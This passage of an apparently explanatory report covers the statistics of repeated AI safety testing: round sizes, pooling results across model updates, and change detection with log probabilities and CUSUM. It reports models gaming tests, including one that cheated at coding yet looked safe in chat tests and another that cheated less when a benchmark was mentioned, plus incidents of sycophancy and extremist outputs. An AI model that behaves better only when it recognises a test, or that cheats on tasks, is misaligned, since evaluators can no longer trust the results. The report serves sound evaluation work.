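The fall is significant only if the 58% baseline is exact. The standard error of a pass rate from 655 runs is about 1.9 points, so a fall of 4 points is 2.1 standard errors, just above the 1.96 required. But the baseline was also measured, and a user called crazygringo pointed out that MarginLab seemed to allow for uncertainty in only one of the two scores. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points, and the fall would be only 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 14% of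 the time. For the fall to be significant, the baseline would need about 6,500 runs, or 130 days of testing at 50 a day. Another user noted that the tracker's graph began only on January 8.

The fall would be more convincing if MarginLab used the same tasks throughout, because differences in difficulty between tasks would cancel out, leaving only the variation between runs of the same task. ClawsBench found an intraclass correlation of 0.48 for its agent tasks. With that value, the standard error of the difference would drop from 2.7 to 2.0 points, and the fall would again be just significant. Comparing results task by task would be a better test of whether the fall is real than comparing averages.

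Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If nothing ever changed, a daily test at the 5% level would still produce about 18 false alarms a year, and the weekly and monthly comparisons would add more. The chance of at least one false daily alarm in the first 22 days would be 68%.

Ofir Press, who helped create the related benchmark SWE-bench, recommended using 300 tasks instead of 50 and running the whole set five or ten times a day. That would mean 1,500 to 3,000 task runs a day, or 30 to 60 times as many. Assuming each task run costs $2.50, the yearly cost would rise from about $46,000 to between $1.4 million and $2.7 million. Press also warned that temporary problems such as overloaded servers can change the score. Several users replied that a test of the service should include such problems because customers experience them too.

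A safety test of the same size would be even less informative. If a model's failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the expected number of failures in 50 runs would rise from 0.5 to 1. At 50 runs a day, collecting the 1,061 items needed for a reliable result would take 22 days.

### Faults that last only a few days

Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, reported in the Hacker News discussion that Anthropic had introduced a fault on January 26 in the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its work. Anthropic reversed the change on January 28.

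MarginLab could have collected at most 150 runs in those three days. If the fault had lowered the pass rate by 4 points, a test of those 150 runs against an exactly known baseline would have had a 17% chance of detecting the drop. An 80% chance would take about 1,200 runs, which means 24 days at 50 runs a day or three days at 400 runs a day.

The fault probably does not explain the whole monthly fall either. A 4-point fall over 655 runs is about 26 fewer passes. If all of those losses came from the 150 runs on those three days, the pass rate for those days must have dropped by more than 17 points, which would have been obvious in their combined results. A smaller effect from the fault, together with chance, fits the reported numbers at least as well.

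A few months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more changes that had made the agent worse. The table shows how many runs a 50-a-day test could have collected while each problem lasted, and how large a drop it would have had an 80% chance of detecting. It assumes independent runs and an exact baseline of 58%:

| Problem | Dates in 2026 | Possible runs | Detectable drop |
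|---|---|---|---|
| Harness fault | January 26 to 28 | 150 | 11 points |
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | 1,700 | 3.4 points |
| Loss of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | 750 | 5 points |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to 20 | 200 | 10 points |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the tester knows when each problem started and ended. But the second and third problems overlapped, and each affected different users. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, which was at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user complaints.

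Larger rounds would not have caught all three bugs. The loss of earlier reasoning began only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour. From then on, the software discarded most of the model's previous reasoning at every turn, so the agent became forgetful and repeated itself. A test that works through each task without a long pause would never trigger this bug, however many runs it included. Anthropic's code reviews and automated tests missed it too, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause.

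Lowering the reasoning effort was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic's internal tests had already shown slightly worse results with the new setting. The company accepted the loss because the agent responded much faster, then reversed the decision after users complained.

The third change is the closest match to a round of testing that was too narrow. Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text the model receives before a user's request. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

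Anthropic does not give the number of items in that test. When a company tries many prompt lines on many tests, some will show a drop by chance, but a drop found in two models is less likely to be due to chance. If the drop was 3 percentage points from a baseline of 58%, detecting it with 80% probability would take about 2,100 runs. At 50 runs a day, that would take six weeks, but the instruction was in use for four days.

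Testing before release avoids this time pressure, because the developer can wait for the results. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable will also go through a waiting period and reach users gradually. Under the budget rule, a developer that changes its prompts often will need either a low fixed cost per round or a large budget.

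### Testing schedules in company policies

Anthropic is one example of a developer that chose fewer, better rounds. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, set a three-month interval between evaluations. In a review from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one set of evaluations three days late and used the extra time to improve its methods for bringing out the model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush.

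On the $100,000 budget above, that change would cut the number of rounds from four to two and raise the money for each from $25,000 to $50,000. The tester could then afford the 42,400-item round that checks 20 categories, but the average wait for the next round would double from 46 to 91 days. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how fast the model changes. A dangerous ability that appears soon after one round could go unmeasured for almost six months.

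The policy has since moved towards written risk assessments. Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports that cover all of Anthropic's deployed models. In May, version 3.3 refined the rules for updates about individual models outside the normal reporting cycle. The policy now calls for reports on a regular cycle, with earlier updates when certain events require them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, lists ability thresholds that should lead to stronger protection, such as giving significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make biological weapons. It recommends that developers respond with a strong argument that their safeguards keep the risk low. The thresholds do not include a failure limit or a number of test items, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show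 that a model has crossed one. Without a failure limit, a tester cannot use the formula for the minimum round size.

A model would cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research had probably helped to double the rate of progress. These numbers define the ability, but a tester would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Adding test items would do little to make that judgement less subjective.

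The policy also allows one analysis to cover a broad category of models, so a developer need not write a new one for every release. This saves fixed costs but relies on the models being similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports on tests done before the model's release in July, uses similar reasoning. It compares Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and finds no new cause for concern. This argument depends on the strength of the evidence about Fable 5 and on how well the tests detect differences between the two models.

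Outsiders have limited ways to check whether a round was large enough. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the Risk Reports for making Anthropic more open but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. Anthropic says it also aims to have independent experts review the reports. The policy remains voluntary, and the company addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents.

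OpenAI tests its models in two ways, with automated tests and with "deep dives" led by experts. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which new abilities could cause severe harm, including biology and chemistry. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The company has therefore built a growing set of automated tests that can keep pace, and it continues to run the deep dives. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the automated tests as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent.

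The budget rule shows why it is attractive to combine deep dives with automated rounds. Suppose a deep dive costs $15,000. A tester with $100,000 could pay for four a year and spend the remaining $40,000 on 19 automated rounds of 1,061 items each. The full $100,000 would buy only six deep dives. If the tester ran only automated rounds, nobody would look for failures that the automated judge cannot recognise.

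OpenAI's timing is more flexible than Anthropic's old six-month rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place throughout" a model's lifecycle, including after deployment. It can draw on monitoring after release and, where relevant, on investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI also commits to reassessing its safeguards if new evidence emerges. This kind of trigger saves money while nothing happens, but it depends on someone noticing the evidence, which cheap checks between full rounds can help with.

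Testing at a set interval or after a trigger does not guarantee a useful round. A developer could meet a six-month deadline with 50 items, or test every update with a set too small to detect the changes that matter. OpenAI's extremism scores, for example, may come from only 53 conversations. If the failure rate started at 5.7%, two independent sets of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the new rate reached about 25%. Detecting the observed rise, to 9.4%, with the same reliability would take about 800 conversations for each model. OpenAI uses the same conversations for both models, which would reduce that number, but probably not to 53.

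## What goes wrong when the model changes between rounds?

A tester who can run only 100 items a week could pool ten weeks of results and treat them as one round of 1,000. Election officials do much the same in an audit when they add a second round of ballots to the first. Pooling works there because every round is drawn from the same set of ballots, which do not change during the audit. A model in public use may change from week to week, and a pooled total can then hide the change.

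### What an election audit takes for granted

An election audit depends on a complete list of ballots, secure storage, and votes that don't change between rounds. The complete list makes a full hand count possible, and the unchanged votes let officials combine the samples from different rounds.

Sampling cannot show whether these conditions hold. Broadrick and colleagues describe a separate *compliance audit*, which checks whether officials stored the ballots securely. If someone swapped enough ballots before the risk-limiting audit began, both that audit and a full hand count could confirm the wrong winner.

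PROVIDENCE has the same limitation. It keeps to its risk limit even if an adversary chooses the round sizes, but only while the reported winner's true vote share stays the same. An adversary who could add ballots for the reported winner between rounds could get a wrong result confirmed more often than the risk limit allows.

Outside safety testers rarely have proof that the developer is still running the same model with the same settings, and that users are still making the same kinds of requests.

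### How a pooled total hides a change

Suppose a model has a failure rate of 0.5% during nine weekly rounds of 100 items. An update then raises the rate to 5%, and the tester runs a tenth round. The expected failure rate over all ten rounds is

(9 × 0.5% + 1 × 5%) / 10 = 0.95%

The expected pooled failure rate passes a 1% limit, although the current model fails five times as often as the limit allows. Because the actual count varies by chance, the pooled total has about a 65% chance of passing, compared with only 4% for the tenth round alone.

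Larger rounds make this mistake more likely. With 1,000 items in each of the ten rounds, the pooled total would pass about 72% of the time, and with 10,000, about 95% of the time. The extra items bring the observed rate closer to the ten-week average of 0.95%, not to the current rate.

A long record of good results also delays the discovery that a model has become worse. After 50 weekly rounds at a 0.5% failure rate, it would take seven rounds at 5% to push the expected average above 1%. The average still shows how often the model failed over the whole period, if people used it equally every week, but a developer cannot use it to decide whether to keep the current version running.

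### When the served system changes

The *served system* is everything that produces the answer a user sees: the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the system prompt, filters, tools, settings and serving software. A change to any of these can change the failure rate.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

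A tester who ran rounds on Wednesday, April 23 and Wednesday, April 30 would have tested the earlier version both times and seen nothing unusual. Spreading one round over that week would have mixed results from several systems, perhaps without the tester knowing, since OpenAI had not announced the update in advance.

More test items would not have helped before the release either, because none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Results from OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

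Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, changed even more abruptly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users. xAI blamed unauthorised changes for the incidents in February and May, according to The Decoder (2025). In May, an employee changed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa (Newsday, 2025).

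xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, as Kachwala (2025) reports in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*. But a published prompt helps a tester only while it matches the one in use. On July 7, an update accidentally brought back old instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) says that the update was live for 16 hours. That is shorter even than the two-day Claude Code fault of January 2026. A weekly test at a random hour would have had about a 10% chance of running during those 16 hours.

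Even a well-timed test could have missed the problem. xAI traced it partly to an instruction to match the tone and context of a user's post, which led Grok to echo extremist views already in a thread. Neutral, standalone questions might have produced few failures, however many the tester asked.

Anthropic's case is different because several versions of the served system were running at once. In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's Jason Clinton as replying that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran exactly the same software. This is the best case for treating a model like a sealed box of ballots, but the rest of the served system can change even when the model file does not.

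In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. At the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on one type of server corrupted some answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.
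- A fault in a compiler, the software that prepares the model's code for a particular chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so the symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first Sonnet 4 problem from August 5 to September 4 and says that it got worse from August 29. According to the explanation Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company's own tests did not capture the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The Decoder reports that Anthropic identified the faults only after numerous complaints from users.

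Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, points out that the misrouting was "sticky", so a session that went to the wrong server tended to stay there. This makes repeated runs much less informative. Suppose that 16% of sessions go to a faulty server with a 5% failure rate, and the rest go to a normal one with a 0.5% rate. (Anthropic reported a loss of quality, not these safety figures.) The average failure rate is 1.22%, above a 1% limit. But a tester who runs every item in one session has an 84% chance of measuring only the normal server. Spreading the items over many sessions would reduce the risk of missing the faulty server, but adding a thousand items to the same session would not.

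After any of these changes, the old results still describe the system that produced them. They are a baseline and a record of what users probably experienced at the time. To judge the current system, the tester needs new items from it, including from every variant that users might reach.

### When users ask for different things

A model's overall failure rate can rise even when the served system stays the same, if users start asking for riskier things. OpenAI says that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds that users adapt to the model's earlier answers and that new kinds of attack may appear.

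Old results can survive this kind of change if the tester recorded them by category. Suppose a model fails on 4% of requests for personal advice and 0.2% of everything else. If personal advice makes up 5% of use, the overall rate is 0.39%. If it grows to 25%, the rate becomes

0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 0.2% = 1.15%

The tester can calculate this from the old results alone and learn that the model no longer meets a 1% limit.

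The new estimate will be less precise, though. A round of 1,061 items that matched the old pattern of use would include only about 53 requests for personal advice. The standard error of the reweighted rate would be about 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be on either side of the limit. More items would help, as long as they were requests for personal advice.

Reweighting assumes that requests within each category have stayed the same. If people who once asked for career advice now ask whether to stop taking their medication, the old 4% may be far too low. And if users have started doing something that no earlier round included, there is no old result to reweight.

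### When test items become known

Testers like to reuse prompts because it makes two versions of a model easier to compare. But the prompts may leak into training data, or a developer may train the model on similar ones to fix failures found in testing. The model can then improve on the test without improving elsewhere. An election audit would be similarly weak if someone knew in advance which ballots officials would check and could alter only the others.

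*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment with a model that had learned to cheat in coding tasks and had become misaligned more generally. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked safe in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Training on prompts of the same type as the test prompts was enough to make it look safe in those tests, even without the test prompts themselves.

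Suppose a model now fails on 0.2% of the items it was trained on and 2% of new ones. If 60% of a test's items were in its training data, the expected failure rate is 0.92%, low enough to pass a 1% limit. Repeating the same test would only make that estimate more precise.

New items would help. A tester who ran about 520 known items and 520 new ones would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.2% and 2%. The new items must be as difficult as the old ones, or the comparison will measure difficulty instead. They also stay new only for a while, because sending prompts to a developer's servers reveals them to the developer.

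Results from before a leak still apply to the model version tested at the time. Later results on the leaked items show how the model behaves on them, which is useful for checking that a particular fault has not returned. These later results are poor evidence about how the model responds to prompts in general.

### When the model recognises a test

Even new items may not represent ordinary use if the model can tell that they are part of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) notes that a model can recognise a test by remembering a published benchmark. Leaked items can therefore cause this problem too. A model can also recognise a test from the way a prompt is written.

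There is now strong evidence that models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, to 12 models and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that it distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six.

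Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether recognising it changes their behaviour. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Kaplan cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In Kaplan's own experiments, which trained models on harmful advice, behaviour changed as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others. But in peralice's scenario, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when one added line mentioned a benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that test recognition is several capabilities, and that safety claims can mislead if they do not specify which one was measured.

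Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave *worse* in a test because it realises that simulated actions have no real consequences, which would cause a false alarm.

Recognition causes a particular problem for repeated testing, because newer models are better at it. Suppose a model fails 3% of the time in ordinary use but only 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test items, the measured rate is

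0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 3% = 1.55%

If an update lets the model recognise 90% of the test prompts as tests, the measured failure rate falls to 0.39%. The model now passes a 1% limit and appears to have improved fourfold, although users still see failures 3% of the time.

If the model can recognize tests, adding more items of the same kind does not correct the problem. Both rounds support claims only about prompts that look like tests, and comparing them is safe only if the new model recognizes tests as often as the old one did. More realistic items may help. For example, a tester can take a real conversation, remove the original model's last reply and have the model under test write a new one. However, the earlier replies may still be another model's writing. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style continued to affect how test-like a transcript seemed, even after they had replaced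 its last nine messages.

Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, but a model may notice without writing it down. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one case that Kaplan cites, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved.

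### When rounds can be combined

The comparison with elections does work if a tester keeps the model version and every setting the same and draws prompts at random from the same collection. The runs are then draws from a fixed distribution, so ten rounds of 100 items amount to 1,000 items, apart from any correlation between them, and the tester can use the same sequential methods as an election auditor.

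This does not require identical answers. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks. The probabilities it assigned to possible next words varied from one request to the next around a steady average. The standard error accounts for this kind of random variation.

Many providers offer *pinned versions*, names that are supposed to always refer to the same model. Providers can switch other names to a newer model at any time. Kaplan cites researchers who used one of these changeable names to test ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test, so an average of the two would not have described either one.

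A pinned model name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. Providers may change their hardware or software, or serve a compressed version of the model to save money. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap test for changes because, they note, users have no practical way to verify that a model has stayed the same.

The tester must also hold the settings fixed, including how much the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning turned off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as that share rose. Its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice when reasoning was turned on, even if three-quarters of the advice was harmful. A tester who combined runs from both settings would average two different failure rates.

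Results for a pinned version apply to people who use that version with the tested settings. If the public uses an app in which the developer keeps changing the model and system prompt, even a precise result for a pinned version may be weak evidence about the app.

### Can old results count for less instead of nothing?

The strictest response to an update is to discard every earlier result. Xie writes that after a sudden change in behaviour, old guarantees "may need to be suspended and rebuilt". Discarding everything can seem wasteful after a small update, so a tester might instead keep the old results but give them less weight.

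If the tester does not know when the model changed, one option is to reduce the weight of every round as it ages. Suppose each round has 100 items and counts for a fixed fraction of the round after it. The table shows what happens after a long series of rounds at 0.5% when one new round has a 5% failure rate:

| Weight of each round relative to the next | Expected estimate after the jump to 5% | Effective sample size if nothing changes |
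|---|---|---|
| 0 (latest round only) | 5% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2.75% | 300 |
| 0.8 | 1.4% | 900 |
| 0.9 | 0.95% | 1,900 |

A weight of 0.9 gives a precise estimate while the model stays the same, but the estimate after the jump is still below a 1% limit. A lower weight reveals the change sooner but makes estimates less precise while the model is stable. The best weight depends on how often and how much the model changes, which the tester usually does not know.

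If the date of the update is known, the tester can apply a single discount w to everything before it:

estimated rate = (w × old failures + new failures) / (w × old items + new items)

Suppose the old version had 5 failures in 1,000 items and the new one has 3 in 100. If the old results get full weight (w = 1), the estimated failure rate is 0.73%. The estimate rises to 1.75% at w = 0.1 and 3% at w = 0. With a 1% limit, the model passes if w is above 0.4 and fails if it is below. The old results can't determine w, so choosing it amounts to guessing how similar the two versions are. A developer who wants to pass has a reason to choose a high w.

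The size of an update is a poor guide to that similarity. OpenAI expected the April GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, but its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic. A few lines of instructions were enough to change Grok. Kaplan cites research in which training on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety training. In Kaplan's own experiments, the harmful shift occurred mainly in particular traits, so a single overall score would have missed it. A discount that is reasonable for one category may therefore be far too generous for another.

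It is better to measure the change by asking both versions the same questions. Kaplan's method first compares two samples from the same model to find out how much they differ by chance. It then compares the model before and after the update. If it finds no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed. The tester can use these measurements to justify keeping some of the old evidence.

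Kaplan's tests reliably detect only shifts of a few percentage points or more, which is too coarse for a 1% failure limit. A model's failure rate could rise from 0.5% to 3% without a clear signal.

A more precise comparison takes almost as many prompts as testing the new version from scratch. Suppose the old version failed on 6 of 2,000 prompts, so the tester is 95% confident that its failure rate was below 0.59%. To conclude that the new version is below 1%, the tester must show that the rate has risen by no more than about 0.4 points. If the two versions disagree on 0.5% of prompts and their true rates are equal, this takes about 1,900 prompts for an 80% chance of success. Testing the new version from scratch, with a true rate of 0.5%, would take about 2,000 prompts for the same chance. The comparison saves only about 100 prompts, and its conclusion is weaker because either of the two 95%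 bounds could be wrong. The tester could be only 90% confident that the new version meets the limit.

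## Can a change be detected without running a full round?

A tester who knows when an update happened can run a new round straight away, but outsiders often don't know. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed the public documents of nine AI developers. Eight keep a change log, but only two use it to flag changes that matter for safety. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model it serves is the one in its safety report.

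A tester may want to know whether the served system has changed and whether its failure rate has risen. Detecting a change takes very little data, because any difference in the output counts, even in the reply to a harmless prompt. More data is needed to tell whether the failure rate has risen, because failures are rare.

### Tracking token probabilities

Along with each reply, some providers return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. Chauvin and colleagues base their cheap test for changes on these numbers. They got them from 23% of the 710 working endpoints they tried on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

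*Log-probability tracking* works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat the request, for example ten times, because the numbers vary slightly between identical requests.
3. Collect a second batch later, and average each token's log probability within each batch. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
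4. Average the differences between the two batches, ignoring their signs:

S = (1/V) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

V is the number of different tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's averages in the first and second batches. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first batch and −0.52, −1.10 and −3.30 in the second. Then S is (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.30)/3 = 0.14.

A *permutation test* shows whether chance could explain a difference that large. The tester pools the 20 replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates S each time. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.14 or more, the p-value is 0.003, which is strong evidence of a change.

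One letter is enough because retraining or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, which slightly shifts even its reply to an unrelated prompt. Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. Across all of them, S was larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one about 92% of the time. The figure was 88% for a test that asks 100 algebra questions and 67% for one that compares longer replies to 25 prompts.

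At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly tracking costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer replies. The $0.14 covers one request an hour, so collecting a batch of ten requests takes ten hours.

The researchers then tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay the same. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change.

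The error rate of these field results is unknown. Instead of using the permutation test, the researchers compared each 24-hour window with the one before and raised an alarm when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. The other two said they could not share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

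Fine-tuning with LoRA, which adjusts small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, was also hard to detect with every method in the comparison. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step.

### When the provider hides the probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. At temperature zero a model should always pick the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny variations in the hardware and software can change which one it picks. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and one token then appears every time.

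The tester sends many one-token prompts, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one reply. Five of these "border inputs" are enough. The tester samples each one 50 times as a reference and then three times at every later check. If a border input has two equally likely replies, all three samples will match 25% of the time by chance. The chance that this happens with all five inputs at once is about 0.1%, if they are independent.

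In a search of 131 endpoints, 78% had at least one border input. The researchers had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's change log confirms one of these changes, when the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one on January 29. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

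The method fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token the model produced. The study also left out expensive endpoints, so it provides little evidence about the most capable models.

### Why a change may not matter for safety

Both methods can detect changes that make no difference to users. In one of the 37 suspected cases, the decoded tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to how the software splits text into tokens.

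*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends a fixed set of prompts and compares the replies, using 800 short requests per check. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about a model served by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Another provider's endpoint varied so much that nearly every check raised an alarm, which made the alarms useless for deciding when to run a safety test.

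Provider labels can be even noisier. OpenAI's older programming interface returns a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each reply. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent 11,600 identical requests to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. They received between 37 and 223 different codes per name, even for versions that OpenAI describes as fixed. A tester who ran a full round whenever a new code appeared would be testing almost constantly.

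### Watching the failure rate with CUSUM

To find out whether failures have become more common, the tester has to keep scoring runs for safety. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence that the failure rate has risen from p₀ to p₁. After each item it updates the score W:

new W = max(0, old W + ln(probability of this result at p₁ / probability at p₀))

The tester raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. For a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, each failure adds ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693 to W and each safe run subtracts about 0.010, so it takes about 68 safe runs to cancel one failure. W tends to fall back to zero while the true rate is 1%, but rises by about 0.0039 per run on average once the rate is 2%.

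The floor at zero keeps a long good record from hiding a recent change, as it would in a pooled total. In the betting terms used earlier, the tester bets that the failure rate has risen and gets a free top-up to $1 whenever their wealth drops below that. The top-ups make a false alarm certain eventually, so testers measure the error by A, the average number of items between false alarms.

The *detection delay* is the number of items, or the time, between a change and the signal that reports it. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives an approximation for large A:

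delay ≈ ln(A)/D, where D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the average evidence each item provides after the change. For a rise from 1% to 2%, D is 0.0039. If the tester accepts one false alarm every 100,000 items, the delay is the natural log of 100,000 divided by D, or 11.5/0.0039, which is about 2,900 items.

No rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay, a result that *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) credits to Moustakides. But the formula assumes a threshold of ln(A), which is very cautious when failures are rare. It would actually give a false alarm only about once in 39 million items. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* contains a finer approximation, and a similar calculation gives a threshold of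 about 5.6 for a false alarm every 100,000 items. The average delay is then about 1,200 items:

| Rise in failure rate | Delay by the formula | Delay with a tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 5% | 160 items | 100 items |
| 1% to 2% | 2,900 items | 1,200 items |
| 1% to 1.5% | 10,500 items | 3,300 items |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 29,800 items | 6,700 items |

Continuous testing still takes a lot of data, but less than testing in full rounds. A single round would need about 3,100 items to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate, with a 1% chance each of a false alarm and a miss. If a tester ran such rounds back to back, a false alarm would come about every 310,000 items. A CUSUM with equally rare false alarms would detect the rise from 1% to 2% after about 1,500 items on average.

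The gaps between false alarms roughly follow an exponential distribution, so even if they average 100,000 items, there is about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000.

The tester also needs a good estimate of the starting rate. If the true starting rate were 1.3% rather than the assumed 1%, false alarms would come about every 10,000 items instead of every 100,000. If it were above 1.44%, W would drift upwards even if the rate never changed. A 1,061-item round that measures a rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so errors of this size are common. A tester should run a much larger first round or use a method that does not assume a known starting rate. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) compares one such method with CUSUM, but for starting rates of 10% to 40%, which are far above most failure limits.

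### Adding model-scored cases to a few human labels

A continuous test also needs a steady supply of judgements, and people can label only a few runs a day. *Prediction-powered* monitoring combines those labels with a much larger number of automated scores. In its simplest form,

estimated failure rate = judge's rate on unlabelled runs + (human rate − judge's rate on labelled runs)

Suppose an automated judge flags 1.9% of 15,000 unlabelled runs. On another 1,000 runs that people have labelled, the judge flags 1.9% and the people find failures in 1.0%. Adding the difference of −0.9 points to the judge's rate on the unlabelled runs gives an estimated failure rate of 1.0%. The estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, provided that the labelled runs are a random sample of the same traffic. A better judge makes the estimate more precise.

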